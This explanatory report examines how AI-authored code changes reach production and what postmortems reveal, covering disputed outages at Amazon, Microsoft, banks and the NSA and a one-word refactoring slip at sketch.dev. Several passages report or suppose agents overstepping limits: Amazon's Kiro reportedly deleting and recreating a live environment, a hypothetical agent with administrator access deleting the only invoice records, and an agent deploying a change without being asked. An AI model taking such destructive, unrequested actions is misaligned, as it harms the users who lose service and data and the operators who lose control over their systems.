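# What incident postmortems reveal about AI-authored changes reaching production systems

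## What is an AI-authored change, and how does it reach production?

An AI-authored change is a change to code, configuration or infrastructure whose content an AI tool mostly produced, regardless of who approved it. The tool is usually a coding agent, which is a program built around a large language model. It takes a request in plain language, reads the existing code, edits files, runs tests and revises its work based on the results. Claude Code, a widely used agent from the AI company Anthropic, is one example; Cursor and GitHub's Copilot are others. An AI-assisted change is one that a person made with some help from such a tool, such as a completed line or a partial draft. Much ordinary work is hard to classify, as when a person rewrites half of what an agent drafted. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how developers review code, draws a similar distinction and reports that reviewers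 rarely see which lines an AI wrote, so they infer it from the description, the tests and the contributor's behaviour.

AI-authored changes became routine during 2026. Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its share offering that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share of merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Anthropic sells Claude Code and is an extreme case, but figures from elsewhere are also high. Google's chief executive said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). On GitHub, the largest code-hosting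 platform, more than 40% of the changes that developers proposed in September began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*.

These percentages measure different things. GitHub counts proposed changes, including some that are never accepted, and only those where it can detect an agent. Google and Anthropic count code. In a survey that EconoTimes cites alongside Google's figure, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI "generated or significantly assisted" an average of 42% of code in 2025, a category that combines authorship and assistance. None of these figures measures the AI-authored share of changes reaching live systems across the industry.

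### From request to live system

Production is the live system that users depend on, as opposed to engineers' test copies. Most companies have a series of checks between a request for a change and production, and a hypothetical example shows the purpose of each one. An online shop loses some orders because its card processor, an outside firm, occasionally takes too long to respond. An engineer asks a coding agent to make the shop try again whenever that happens.

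The agent writes a short loop that retries the charge up to three times. It can run the code as it writes and fix anything that produces an error, but it cannot catch a violation of a requirement that nobody wrote down, in this case that a customer must not be charged twice for the same purchase. The processor sometimes charges the card but fails to respond in time, so the retry charges the customer again.

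Next, the agent saves its edits as a commit, which is a recorded set of changes with a message attached. It then opens a pull request (PR) to submit the changes for review before anyone merges them into the shared codebase. A PR shows the new lines alongside the old ones, so reviewers can see edits that nobody asked for, but not the unchanged code and outside services that the new lines depend on.

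Automated review usually comes first because it takes little effort to run. The scanning programs, some of them AI models themselves, catch faults with a known shape, such as a password left in the source, but have little information to help them catch faults that depend on how another company's system behaves. Then a colleague reads the PR. Human review can catch a bad approach or a conflict with something the reviewer knows, but it tends to miss problems that neither the reviewer nor the description brings to mind. Work also piles up at this stage. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data from 718 firms and found that reviews took longer after firms adopted coding agents. In the shop's case, the colleague sees a tidy loop and approves it.

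Automated tests run the code on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They mostly catch failures that somebody thought to test for. The shop's tests replace the real payment processor with a stand-in that either accepts or refuses a charge. The stand-in never simulates a processor that charges the card but sends no response, so every test passes.

The engineer merges the PR, and the loop becomes part of the code that everyone else builds on. Merging detects when two people have edited the same lines, but not when edits in different places contradict each other.

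A careful company then uses a staged rollout, releasing the change to a small share of machines or users and widening it only if measurements stay normal. This catches faults that quickly affect something the team measures, but misses faults that appear only under full load, with a rare kind of customer, or at the end of the month. In the shop's first measurements, failed payments drop by half among the 1% of customers who get the new version, so the shop releases it to everyone.

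Monitoring, the dashboards and alarms that track the live system, detects a problem only if it causes abnormal values in the quantities somebody chose to record. Nobody at the shop records charges per order, so the shop first learns of the problem when a customer sends an email with a bank statement attached.

The last step is rollback, which returns the system to the previous version. Engineers often do this with a revert, a later change that undoes the earlier one. Rollback stops a known fault from doing further damage, but it doesn't find faults or undo the damage already done. For example, the shop restores its old payment code in ten minutes but then spends three weeks issuing refunds.

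Many changes take a shorter path. A small team may have no staged rollout, and many companies let settings-file edits or commands run directly on a live server skip some checks they require for ordinary code.

### Four roles for AI in an incident

A headline blaming AI for an outage can mean several different things, and the remedy depends on which. In the shop's case, an AI wrote the faulty change and it went through the usual checks, so people seeking a remedy would look at the tests, the rollout and the review.

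AI can also act directly on a live system. Suppose an accounting firm gives an agent administrator access and asks it to free some disk space, and the agent deletes a folder holding the only copy of last year's invoices. There is no pull request for anyone to review, and the firm has set no limit on what the agent can delete.

Sometimes AI gives advice that a person follows. Suppose an engineer on night duty asks a chatbot how to clear a stuck queue, copies the suggested command into a terminal and deletes 6,000 waiting orders. The server's records would show a person typing a command, and investigators won't learn that a chatbot suggested it unless the engineer tells them.

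AI's role in an incident is easiest to misreport when AI finds a flaw and the hurried repair causes the failure. For example, an AI scanner might report a real security hole in a login service. A human engineer writes a patch within the hour and skips the staged rollout because attackers may already know about the hole. The patch locks out every customer with an older phone. AI wrote none of the faulty code, but a loose account could easily suggest that it caused the outage.

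The roles can combine. For example, an agent may write a bad change and then deploy it without being asked. Companies and journalists have disagreed about which role, if any, AI played in some outages.

### What a postmortem contains

A postmortem is an account of an incident and its causes, written by the people responsible for the system. It typically starts with the harm (who lost service and for how long), then follows events from the triggering change through detection to recovery, and ends with a list of fixes, each assigned to someone. Companies keep most postmortems internal, and the ones they publish mainly cover failures that customers had already noticed.

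Engineers write about contributing factors rather than a single cause. A contributing factor is a condition without which the incident would not have happened or would have been smaller. The double charges had at least four: the loop itself, a processor that charged before it answered, a stand-in that did not do the same, and the lack of any count of charges per order. If the shop had counted charges, the staged rollout would have exposed the fault while it affected 1% of customers. Engineers list all four because treating the loop as "the cause", though defensible, would leave the other three in place for the next change. Another reason is that people who expect punishment stop volunteering what they did, so many companies keep their postmortems "blameless" and describe decisions without naming who made them.

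Under that convention, a postmortem that doesn't say who wrote a change often doesn't say whether the author was a person or an agent either. "A configuration change introduced a fault" is a normal sentence in both cases. Public versions also usually leave out the instructions the agent received, how long the reviewer spent on the PR, and whether anyone had doubts. Commercial interest may shape the rest of the account, since a company that sells AI tools has a reason to describe their part narrowly, and a company that wants to blame a supplier has a reason to emphasize it. A postmortem that never mentions AI is therefore weak evidence that no AI was involved.

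Postmortems also cannot establish how often AI-authored changes fail, however many are collected, because each describes one failure and omits the changes that shipped without trouble.

### How teams record AI authorship, and how they lose it

Nearly all software teams keep their code in Git, a system that stores every commit with its author's name, email address and message. Most public evidence of AI authorship comes from these fields. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes how agents usually mark their commits. An agent often lists its user as the main author and adds itself as co-author in a trailer, a line in a fixed format at the end of the commit message. Less commonly, the agent is listed as the author. Some agents also add a line such as "Generated by: Claude".

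Projects can also ask contributors to declare AI use in the PR with a label or statement. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) cites picoclaw, an open-source project that requires every PR to state whether it is fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated, or mostly human-written. According to the same paper, it is unclear whether contributors comply with such rules.

The fullest record of an AI-authored change is the tool's session log, which includes the prompts and the agent's steps. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a project that linked readable session logs to the development task each one served. The AI-written summaries of those logs shortened or obscured how the agent had reached its decisions. The project also treated the person directing the work as the author, however much of the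 code the agent produced. That rule makes sense for accountability, but it doesn't help anyone count AI-authored changes, since every one of them lists a human author.

Marks of AI authorship are easily lost. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, that Cursor lets users and administrators turn off its trailer, and that the default for crediting Copilot in one popular code editor changed in three consecutive releases. The mark is often on the PR rather than the individual commits, so searching only the commits will miss it. Code completion inside an editor leaves no explicit trace.

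The share of AI-authored changes that a study misses depends on which evidence it uses. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories, which store a project's code and its history. They combined several kinds of evidence and found 850,157 Claude Code commits in the October 2025 copy. Searching for the agent's own account, the method most adoption studies rely on, would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. In the December 2024 copy, 92,276 projects contained Copilot instruction files, but fewer than 0.5% of commits showed any sign of Copilot. An instruction file shows that somebody set the tool up, but not who wrote a given line.

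Searches for AI-authored changes can also count human work by mistake. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, looked for signs of agents in the commits that public security advisories cite as fixes. Their automated search returned 498 advisories, but they discarded 29 because a human contributor's name had matched a tool's name. In 21 of the remaining 469, the only sign of an agent was the presence of instruction or configuration files.

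Even a PR accurately labelled as AI or human work can contain a mixture of both. Horikawa and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 45.1% of merged Claude Code PRs underwent further changes, and another in which 5.0% of 6,618 PRs labelled as human work contained explicit agent identifiers. They also describe a contributor to an open-source media player who submitted a PR that touched 95 files and added 8,770 lines, with no agent's signature on any commit. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. By the definitions above, they disagreed about whether the change was AI-authored or AI-assisted, and the available evidence does not show who was right.

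It is hard to tell afterwards, from the text of a change, whether an agent wrote it. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, stripped out the signatures and trained programs to tell agents' commits from human ones. Given one commit of each kind, the best program picked out the agent's about 86% of the time. But signed agent commits made up only about 6% of the test data, and at that share no more than a third of the commits that a program flagged had carried an agent's signature. Some of the apparent false alarms may be unsigned agent work, which is the kind such programs would be needed to find. Most of the signal came from the size of the change and the length of the commit message (a median of 73 words for Claude Code, 10 for people), so a developer who shortens the message removes much of the evidence.

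Large studies of AI-written code rely on the signs of AI use that developers chose to leave visible. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) identified 302,600 AI-authored commits by matching logins, email addresses, author names and co-author trailers, and acknowledges that this does not cover all AI-assisted changes. When a study compares such commits with "human" ones, the human group contains an unknown amount of unlabeled AI work, which can make a real difference between the groups harder to detect.

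## Which outages can be traced to AI, and how firmly?

News reports have linked AI to outages at Amazon, Microsoft, several large American banks and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The evidence ranges from an admission by the system's operator to little more than the timing of the outage. This section uses four grades of evidence to help separate confirmed cases from rumours.

| Grade | Evidence | Example |
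|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The operator says that AI wrote the change that failed | An outage at sketch.dev, a coding-agent service whose engineers wrote that a language model had produced the faulty code |
| Disputed | People with apparent knowledge say that AI was involved, and the operator denies it or gives another cause | Amazon's cloud incident of December 2025 |
| Indirect | AI contributed, for instance by giving advice or finding a flaw, but did not write the change | One of Amazon's retail incidents of March 2026 |
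| Suspected | Observers infer a role for AI from timing or from how widely engineers now use it | The failure of Apple's App Store in November 2026 |

The grades reflect both what AI did and who vouches for it. An operator's admission that an engineer followed bad AI advice is good evidence that AI played a role, but a smaller one than writing the change. Operators know their systems best and also have the most to lose, so an admission that hurts the operator deserves more weight than a denial that protects it.

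### Amazon's cloud incident of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, had a 13-hour interruption to one system that its customers use. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the set of servers, settings and stored data that a service runs on. Rebuilding one from scratch is a reasonable way to clear a fault in a test copy, but in production, users lose the service until the rebuild finishes.

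Amazon responded with a public rebuttal that GeekWire described as unusually pointed. Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and traced the problem to a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. A badly configured role can allow far more than the job needs. Amazon said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted.

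The two accounts overlap. In its rebuttal, Amazon denies that AI was the cause, but not that engineers were using Kiro or that Kiro deleted the environment. The agent's plan and its overly broad role can both be contributing factors. With a narrower role, the agent could not have deleted anything important, and with a more cautious plan, the broad role would have done no harm that day. Amazon also argued that the same problem could arise with any developer tool or with manual work. That is true of the permissions, but it doesn't show that an engineer working by hand would have chosen to delete a live environment.

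The Financial Times's sources also described a second outage involving AI tools. According to The Stack, a senior Amazon employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Taken literally, that denial does not rule out an incident elsewhere in the company, or one that never reached AWS customers. The evidence for the second event is still weaker than for the first, because Amazon agrees that the December interruption happened.

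TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS wrote an internal postmortem of the December event but never released it. The postmortem could probably settle much of the dispute if it included the commands Kiro ran, the permissions it held and any point at which a person approved the plan. The reported sequence is plausible, since agents at other companies have deleted live data, but the case remains disputed without those records.

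Amazon announced new safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning that a second person must approve before someone works on the live system. The Stack points out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. This requirement is consistent with either account of the cause, because a reviewer might have noticed the excessive permissions or the plan to delete.

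### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

About three weeks after that exchange, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a single week, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The worst lasted nearly six hours, during which customers could not complete purchases, check their account details or see prices. Amazon attributed that outage to an erroneous "software code deployment", according to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, asked staff to attend a normally optional weekly operations meeting and promised a "deep dive" into the problems.

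The dispute over AI began with a document prepared for that meeting. An early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of the previous year. Someone removed the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions, so the evidence for the edit is good, but the reason for it is unknown. An editor may have removed an embarrassing finding or corrected a draft that blamed AI without enough support.

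CNBC also obtained internal documents. According to its report, which Roytburg also summarises, Treadwell wrote that the site's availability had not been good recently and that the company had not fully established "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI. Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to deployments affecting the most critical parts of the retail site.

In a second rebuttal, Amazon said the week's outages were unrelated, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said it had since updated its internal guidance. It also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions, but other outlets kept repeating them.

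Much of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in scope. Amazon's denial covers one week of outages, while the deleted wording referred to a pattern over several months. The wording also concerned "GenAI-assisted changes", which is a broader category than "AI-written code" because it includes changes a person typed after consulting a chatbot. AI assistance could therefore have contributed to earlier outages, as the document's drafter claimed, even if Amazon is right that no AI-authored change caused that week's outages.

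AI's role in the wiki incident was indirect, and Amazon's admission makes it one of the better-documented cases of its kind. At least four things had to go wrong: the wiki page was out of date, the tool presented its contents as current advice, the engineer acted on the advice, and Amazon's systems let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon itself named the last of these, but it described the cause as "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own account of what the engineer was following. A stale wiki page can also mislead someone who reads it directly, but that person may see its date or notice an obsolete name. An answer that leaves out those clues gives the reader less reason to doubt it.

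Amazon did not say which outage the wiki advice affected. Roytburg's headline ties the bad advice to the retail site's crashes in general, although the only cause Amazon gave for the six-hour failure was a faulty code deployment. Wharton's business-school commentary *Governing AI Agents* presents the outages as a stumble in "deploying AI in production" and relies on the internal wording about AI-assisted changes, though it also includes Amazon's denial. Someone who reads only these later accounts could easily conclude that an AI-authored change took Amazon's shop offline for six hours, which nobody has confirmed.

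Amazon also did not explain how it determined that none of the code was AI-written. The check would be simple if its own tools keep good records, as they may. But if investigators relied on engineers' recollections or on marks in the commit history, they could have missed some AI work, especially since Amazon's leaders reportedly wanted 80% of developers to use its AI coding tool every week. The size of the losses is also uncertain, because Amazon's rebuttal gives no count of lost orders to confirm or correct the reported figures.

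The controls that followed are also disputed. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement, and its rebuttal calls reports of new approval rules for engineers using AI tools false. Treadwell's "controlled friction" may explain part of the disagreement, since an extra approval for every change to the checkout system, whoever or whatever wrote it, would slow AI-assisted work without being a rule about AI. Because Amazon denies having the senior approval rule, it cannot be cited as a safeguard that the company tested.

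### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

Email and other Microsoft 365 services failed for many customers on 12 November 2026 and stayed impaired for almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of Microsoft's final report. The outage was one of several large failures that month, and people quickly suspected AI. Microsoft published a much more detailed explanation than Amazon had, and did not blame AI.

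The fault was a latent defect, one already in production but harmless until particular conditions coincide. In July, Microsoft had installed a Windows update made specifically for its network gateways, the servers that connect customers to the email service and many other products. The update caused lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource, so that two tasks don't corrupt it. When too many tasks need the same lock, the ones waiting can use up a server's processor time and memory.

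Servers with more processor cores run more tasks at once, which makes this kind of pile-up worse. According to Microsoft's preliminary account of 15 November, its load tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer cores (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). The update passed those tests and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

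Three conditions then coincided, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), published on 20 November. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, traffic from the meeting and chat service Teams had shifted onto the gateways that carry email, and North American demand was at its daily peak. Microsoft said the gateways would normally have coped with all three together, but this time some of them stopped responding. The system redirected their traffic to healthy servers, as designed, and the extra load set off the same defect there. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) adds that the barriers meant to keep a failure in one region from reaching others did not work, which the preliminary report did not explain.

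The defect's age also slowed the recovery, because Microsoft's usual ways of undoing a change work best on recent changes and this one was months old. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour, then bring servers back in batches because waiting traffic overloaded each one as it restarted.

Microsoft's explanation changed over eight days. According to *Microsoft 365 Outage* (Millward, 2026), on 13 November the company blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade whose fault had surfaced after a recent network change. Two days later it named the July update and said that an unrelated issue had taken nearly 14% of server capacity out of service. The final report attributes the reduced capacity to planned maintenance. Such revisions are normal during an investigation, and they are a good reason to distrust any confident account of a large outage in its first days,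 including the operator's.

They also affect how much weight to give Microsoft's one direct comment on AI. On 13 November, before it had publicly identified the July update as the source of the defect, the company said that the outage came from "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents". The statement counts strongly against an attack or an uncontrolled agent on the network, which were the fears at the time. It is less clear whether Microsoft had also checked who wrote the July update. Neither the denial nor the final report's summary of the cause identifies the update's author, human or AI.

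On this evidence, the outage belongs in none of the four grades, because the operator has given a specific technical cause and ruled out AI. A coding agent or an engineer working without AI could have made the same mistake, and the load tests would have missed it either way because they ran on the wrong machines.

### Did rushed patches take down the banks and the NSA?

Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages within days of Microsoft's, and an internal communications network at the NSA failed as well. Around 18 November, the *Washington Sun*, a news outlet, reported that bank executives and NSA officials had both told Congress that AI models had found large numbers of security flaws, and that the rush to install patches for them before attackers could exploit them had overwhelmed their systems. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes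 a congressional official who told the *Sun* that organisations were pushing through "more than the system was designed for".

If that account is right, AI's role was indirect. Tangermann's headline is much stronger, although the article acknowledges "nuance in exactly how" AI was involved.

The claim spread quickly, but at first it rested on a report in the *Sun* that relied on three anonymous sources. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Inside the secret briefings* (Ibbetson, 2026) repeated the report on the day it was circulating, without adding independent evidence.

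The office of Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, provided somewhat firmer support. Warner's own statement complained in general terms that AI was outpacing the ability to manage its consequences. His spokesperson went further and told Forlini (2026, *'A failure of implementation'*) that botched patches were linked to both the NSA failure and the "banking outages". Unlike an anonymous source, the senator's office is accountable for what it says, and a senior member of that committee is likely to hear from the NSA. But the spokesperson may have been describing the same briefings as the *Sun*'s sources, in which case the two reports are not independent.

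Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), a fact-check published on 18 November, found that statements from JPMorgan, the NSA and the Federal Aviation Administration, which had halted flights nationwide that month, contradicted the *Sun*'s account. It rated the main claim misleading, and rated as unproven the broader idea that AI-driven patching had caused the whole wave of outages. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, attributed the outages instead to organisations putting "new technology" on top of very old computer systems.

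Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, saw no sign of a coordinated cyberattack, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio saw no evidence that the incidents were linked, according to Ibbetson. Neither statement rules out that several organisations each broke their own systems while hurrying to patch them, since this would involve no attacker and no technical connection between the failures. The explanations from JPMorgan and the NSA count more strongly against this possibility because they concern the particular systems that failed.

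On 24 November, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, attributed recent banking glitches to real-time AI cybersecurity patching and assured customers that their money was safe, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026). This is the best evidence for the patching claim because it came from a named person with access to the facts and matches what outsiders already knew about the bank's workload. Forlini cites an October CNBC report that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by Mythos, an Anthropic model.

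Moynihan's explanation still falls well short of a postmortem, which would trace a specific outage to a specific patch. It is also a comfortable explanation for a bank, since customers may more readily forgive a failure that happened while the bank was protecting them than a failed upgrade. "AI cybersecurity patching" could mean that people wrote patches for flaws that AI had found, or that AI wrote the patches too. The patches would be AI-authored changes only in the second case.

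The evidence therefore differs by organisation. Bank of America's glitches are classed as indirect based on its chief executive's statement. The NSA and JPMorgan failures remain disputed. The evidence for Wells Fargo consists of the Warner spokesperson's general reference to banking outages and what the anonymous sources said about banks as a group. The failures at Apple and United Airlines that month are only suspected cases, because they appear in lists of outages without evidence about their causes. The patching theory fits Microsoft's outage poorly because it depends on a sudden rush of new changes, and Microsoft's July update had been running for more than three months.

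Forlini's interviews with people in the industry suggest two ways rushed patching could cause an outage. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit group, said that staff facing so many fixes do not always have time to test each one fully, so a single bad patch can get through. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, said that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems it touches. The *Sun*'s sources instead described a volume of updates that overwhelmed systems even if each patch was sound. More testing would help with bad patches and a slower schedule would help with volume, but both delay the repair of holes that attackers may already know about. Steinhauer considers some disruption acceptable, comparing it to closing a bridge to repair a crack.

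None of these commentators claimed to have investigated the outages. Nikesh Arora, whose company Palo Alto Networks sells security products, said that "a deluge of patches" had caused some of the outages, but did not say which.

### Why so few cases are confirmed

Confirming that an AI-written change caused an outage requires a record of who or what wrote the change, and an operator willing to share it. These records are often poor, because marks of AI authorship are easily lost from a project's history. Investigators also have to find the faulty change before they can ask who wrote it, which can mean going back months, as it did at Microsoft. AI advice is even harder to trace than AI-written changes.

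Operators also rarely volunteer what they know. The December incident at AWS became widely known about two months later, when four people talked to a newspaper. Amazon disclosed the outdated wiki page while rebutting a more damaging story. The company says it reviews its incidents through an internal process called Correction of Error, so its files may contain similar cases, and so may those of any large firm.

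Companies have commercial reasons for this reticence. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon sells Kiro by subscription and that its leaders had set the 80% weekly target for their own developers. Saying publicly that the tool had deleted a live system would have been awkward for both the sales team and the managers enforcing the target. Legal exposure also encourages caution, since an operator facing claims has little to gain from naming an AI tool in its account. Microsoft's final report opens with a notice that the company makes no warranties about the information in it, and by then a distributor was already helping customers gather evidence for service credits, the partial refunds that a provider owes for downtime.

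Organisations can also have reasons to exaggerate AI's role. A security company may win business if the public believes that AI has created an emergency, and an organisation may prefer to blame a new and frightening technology for an old maintenance failure. It would be a mistake to assume that every company denying AI's involvement is hiding it.

Recording incidents as "user error" hides more cases. Amazon used the phrase in both of its rebuttals, once for engineers who gave an agent the wrong permissions and once for an engineer who trusted a tool's advice. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, sarcastically noted that in Amazon's version of the second incident, the AI had not written bad code but had only read something. The label is defensible, since a person did make a mistake each time. But a person chooses to run every agent, grants its permissions or accepts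 its output, so the same reasoning could classify almost any AI failure as user error.

How a company labels its incidents affects both its press statements and whether it finds incidents to be more common with AI tools. After the December incident came to light, Amazon said it had "not seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools", and it stood by that statement in March. It supplied no data that would let outsiders check, according to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. If Amazon's internal records follow its public statements, a search for outages caused by AI would miss both the deleted environment and the outdated wiki page.

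## How can a change look right and still break the system?

Engineers at sketch.dev confirmed that a language model wrote the change that took their service down in July 2025. While moving code from one file to another, the model replaced one word with another that read naturally in context.

A change is "locally plausible, globally wrong" if it satisfies the request and everything visible in the edited lines, but breaks an invariant that holds somewhere else. An invariant is a condition that must stay true whatever else changes, such as "no customer pays twice for one order". These hypothetical changes all read correctly:

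| Where the invariant holds | The change | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Another file | A function that looks up customers now returns an empty result for an unknown customer, where it used to return an error | Code in another file takes "no error" to mean that the customer exists |
| An outside service | A shop retries a card payment that got no response | The card processor had already taken the money |
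| The stored data | The login page requires every account to have a postcode | Accounts from before 2019 have none, so their owners cannot log in |
| The load | A report fetches each order with its own database query | The report works for 20 orders and overwhelms the database at 200,000 |
| An unwritten convention | An engineer deletes a database column that no code uses | The finance team copies that column into a spreadsheet every quarter |

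A competent engineer who has never seen the rest of the system could find a plain coding error, such as a 10% discount that multiplies the price by 1.1, by reading only the request and the edited lines. If the engineer would also need to know about the old accounts or the finance team's spreadsheet to find the fault, the change is locally plausible, globally wrong.

Code can also do exactly what somebody asked for and still fail because the requirement was wrong. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses sometimes made the program look frozen. The setting worked as designed, but users turned out to prefer slower and better answers. Anthropic's postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, calls the change "the wrong tradeoff", and the company reversed it on 7 April.

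Whether a fault counts as a coding error depends on what people have written down. If the request for a payment retry had included the rule that no customer may pay twice, a retry loop that could charge someone twice would be a coding error, and a reviewer could find it by comparing the code with the request.

Load is an especially easy condition to miss because it isn't stated in the code. Belanger (2026), in *Coding agents supercharge Murphy's Law*, describes an agent that was debugging failed automated checks and asked permission to run a three-line script that would list a project's recent runs on GitHub and download the logs of each one. The script was a valid answer to the request, but Belanger, a co-founder of the software company Hatchet, refused because it would put more load than necessary on GitHub's servers, which were already failing that day.

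David Loker of CodeRabbit described to Fortune a near miss in which an AI assistant wrote code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's own systems. The code would have crashed the production database. CodeRabbit sells automated code review, so it benefits from such stories.

### One word in the sketch.dev code

The model at sketch.dev was refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) defines a correct refactoring as one where the program still compiles and the old and new versions behave identically as far as anyone using them can observe. Moving a block of code to another file is among the simplest refactorings.

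The block dealt with "installations", the customer accounts on which the service's app was installed. The Go code below is a simplified reconstruction, and most of its names are invented. It goes through the installations one by one and requests each one's repositories from an outside service, a page at a time.

```go
for _, inst := range installations {
    page := 1
    for {
        repos, next, err := listRepos(inst, page)
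        if err != nil {
            log(err)
            break // continue with other installations
        }
        save(repos)
        if next == 0 {
            break
        }
        page = next
    }
}
```

In the moved version, the first `break` had become `continue`:

```go
            continue // continue with other installations
```

In Go, `break` leaves the innermost loop that contains it, and `continue` skips to that loop's next iteration. Suppose the request for page 1 of one installation fails. The original code logs the error and leaves the inner loop, and the outer loop moves on to the next installation. Only that one customer's list is missing.

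The moved code also logs the error, but then returns to the top of the inner loop. The page number is still 1, so the program sends the same request again. If the first failure was temporary, the second attempt succeeds and nobody notices the problem. If the failure is lasting, for instance because the customer has withdrawn the app's permission, the program keeps logging the error and repeating the request without pause or limit. Schneier (2025), in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, summarises the result as an error-logging statement that became an infinite loop and crashed the system.

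The fault did no harm as long as every call succeeded, so the moved code could run normally for a while after its release. When the service slowed down, the engineers first blamed slow database queries, which was a reasonable guess because they are a common cause of slow websites. The slow queries were probably a symptom of the loop, because a loop that never pauses takes processor time away from everything else on the machine. Speeding up the queries would have left the cause in place.

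The outage is a borderline case of the definition. The model was asked to move the code unchanged but altered one word, which would normally make this a plain coding error. A very careful reader of the new file could also have noticed that the page number never advances after a failure. But the comment on the line matched the wrong word, and the clearest evidence of the right one was in the lines the model had deleted from the other file.

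### Did the comment mislead the model?

The comment was accurate in the original code. `break` ended only the inner loop, so the outer loop went on to the other installations, and the comment used "continue" in that ordinary English sense. The line needed `break` because Go's `continue` would have started the next iteration of the inner loop.

A language model writes text piece by piece, and at each step it favours what is likely given the text so far. A comment beginning with "continue" makes the keyword `continue` more likely on that line. The keyword is also a very common way to handle an error inside a loop, since programs often skip a bad item and go on to the next one. Only the exact text of the original made `break` more likely.

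Experiments support the idea that a model can follow a comment over the code itself. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 17 models predicted the output of short Python programs, then added comments that contradicted the code. The comments didn't change what the programs did, but the models' accuracy fell by an average of 13.5 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost only 6 to 7 points across the two sets of programs, but it lost 10 points on one set and 32 on the other when the comments gave a plausible but wrong hint about the output.

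These were mostly models from 2024, and Lam and colleagues found that newer and larger models were less easily misled, as were models that reasoned step by step before answering. The test also used false comments and required models to work out a result, whereas at sketch.dev the comment was true but easy to misread, and the model only had to copy the code it was moving. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found a weaker effect, with bug-fixing models performing the same or slightly worse when comments described the faulty version of the code. The comment is still a good but unproven explanation of the slip. A direct test would repeat the move many times with and without the comment and count the altered words.

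### Why copying is difficult for a language model

A person who moves a block of code normally cuts and pastes it, and the computer copies every character. The model at sketch.dev wrote the block out again, so it could make a mistake in any word, including those that nobody intended to change.

Editing tools catch some of these slips. To replace part of a file, an agent typically supplies the old text and the new text, and the tool searches the file for the old text. According to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), tools that demand an exact match cause most agent errors in practice, because agents reproduce the existing text slightly wrong, for example with different spacing. The tool then rejects the edit and the agent tries again. The tool can't check the new text this way, because in an ordinary edit the new text is supposed to differ from what was there before.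 It accepts the edit whether the agent writes `break` or `continue`.

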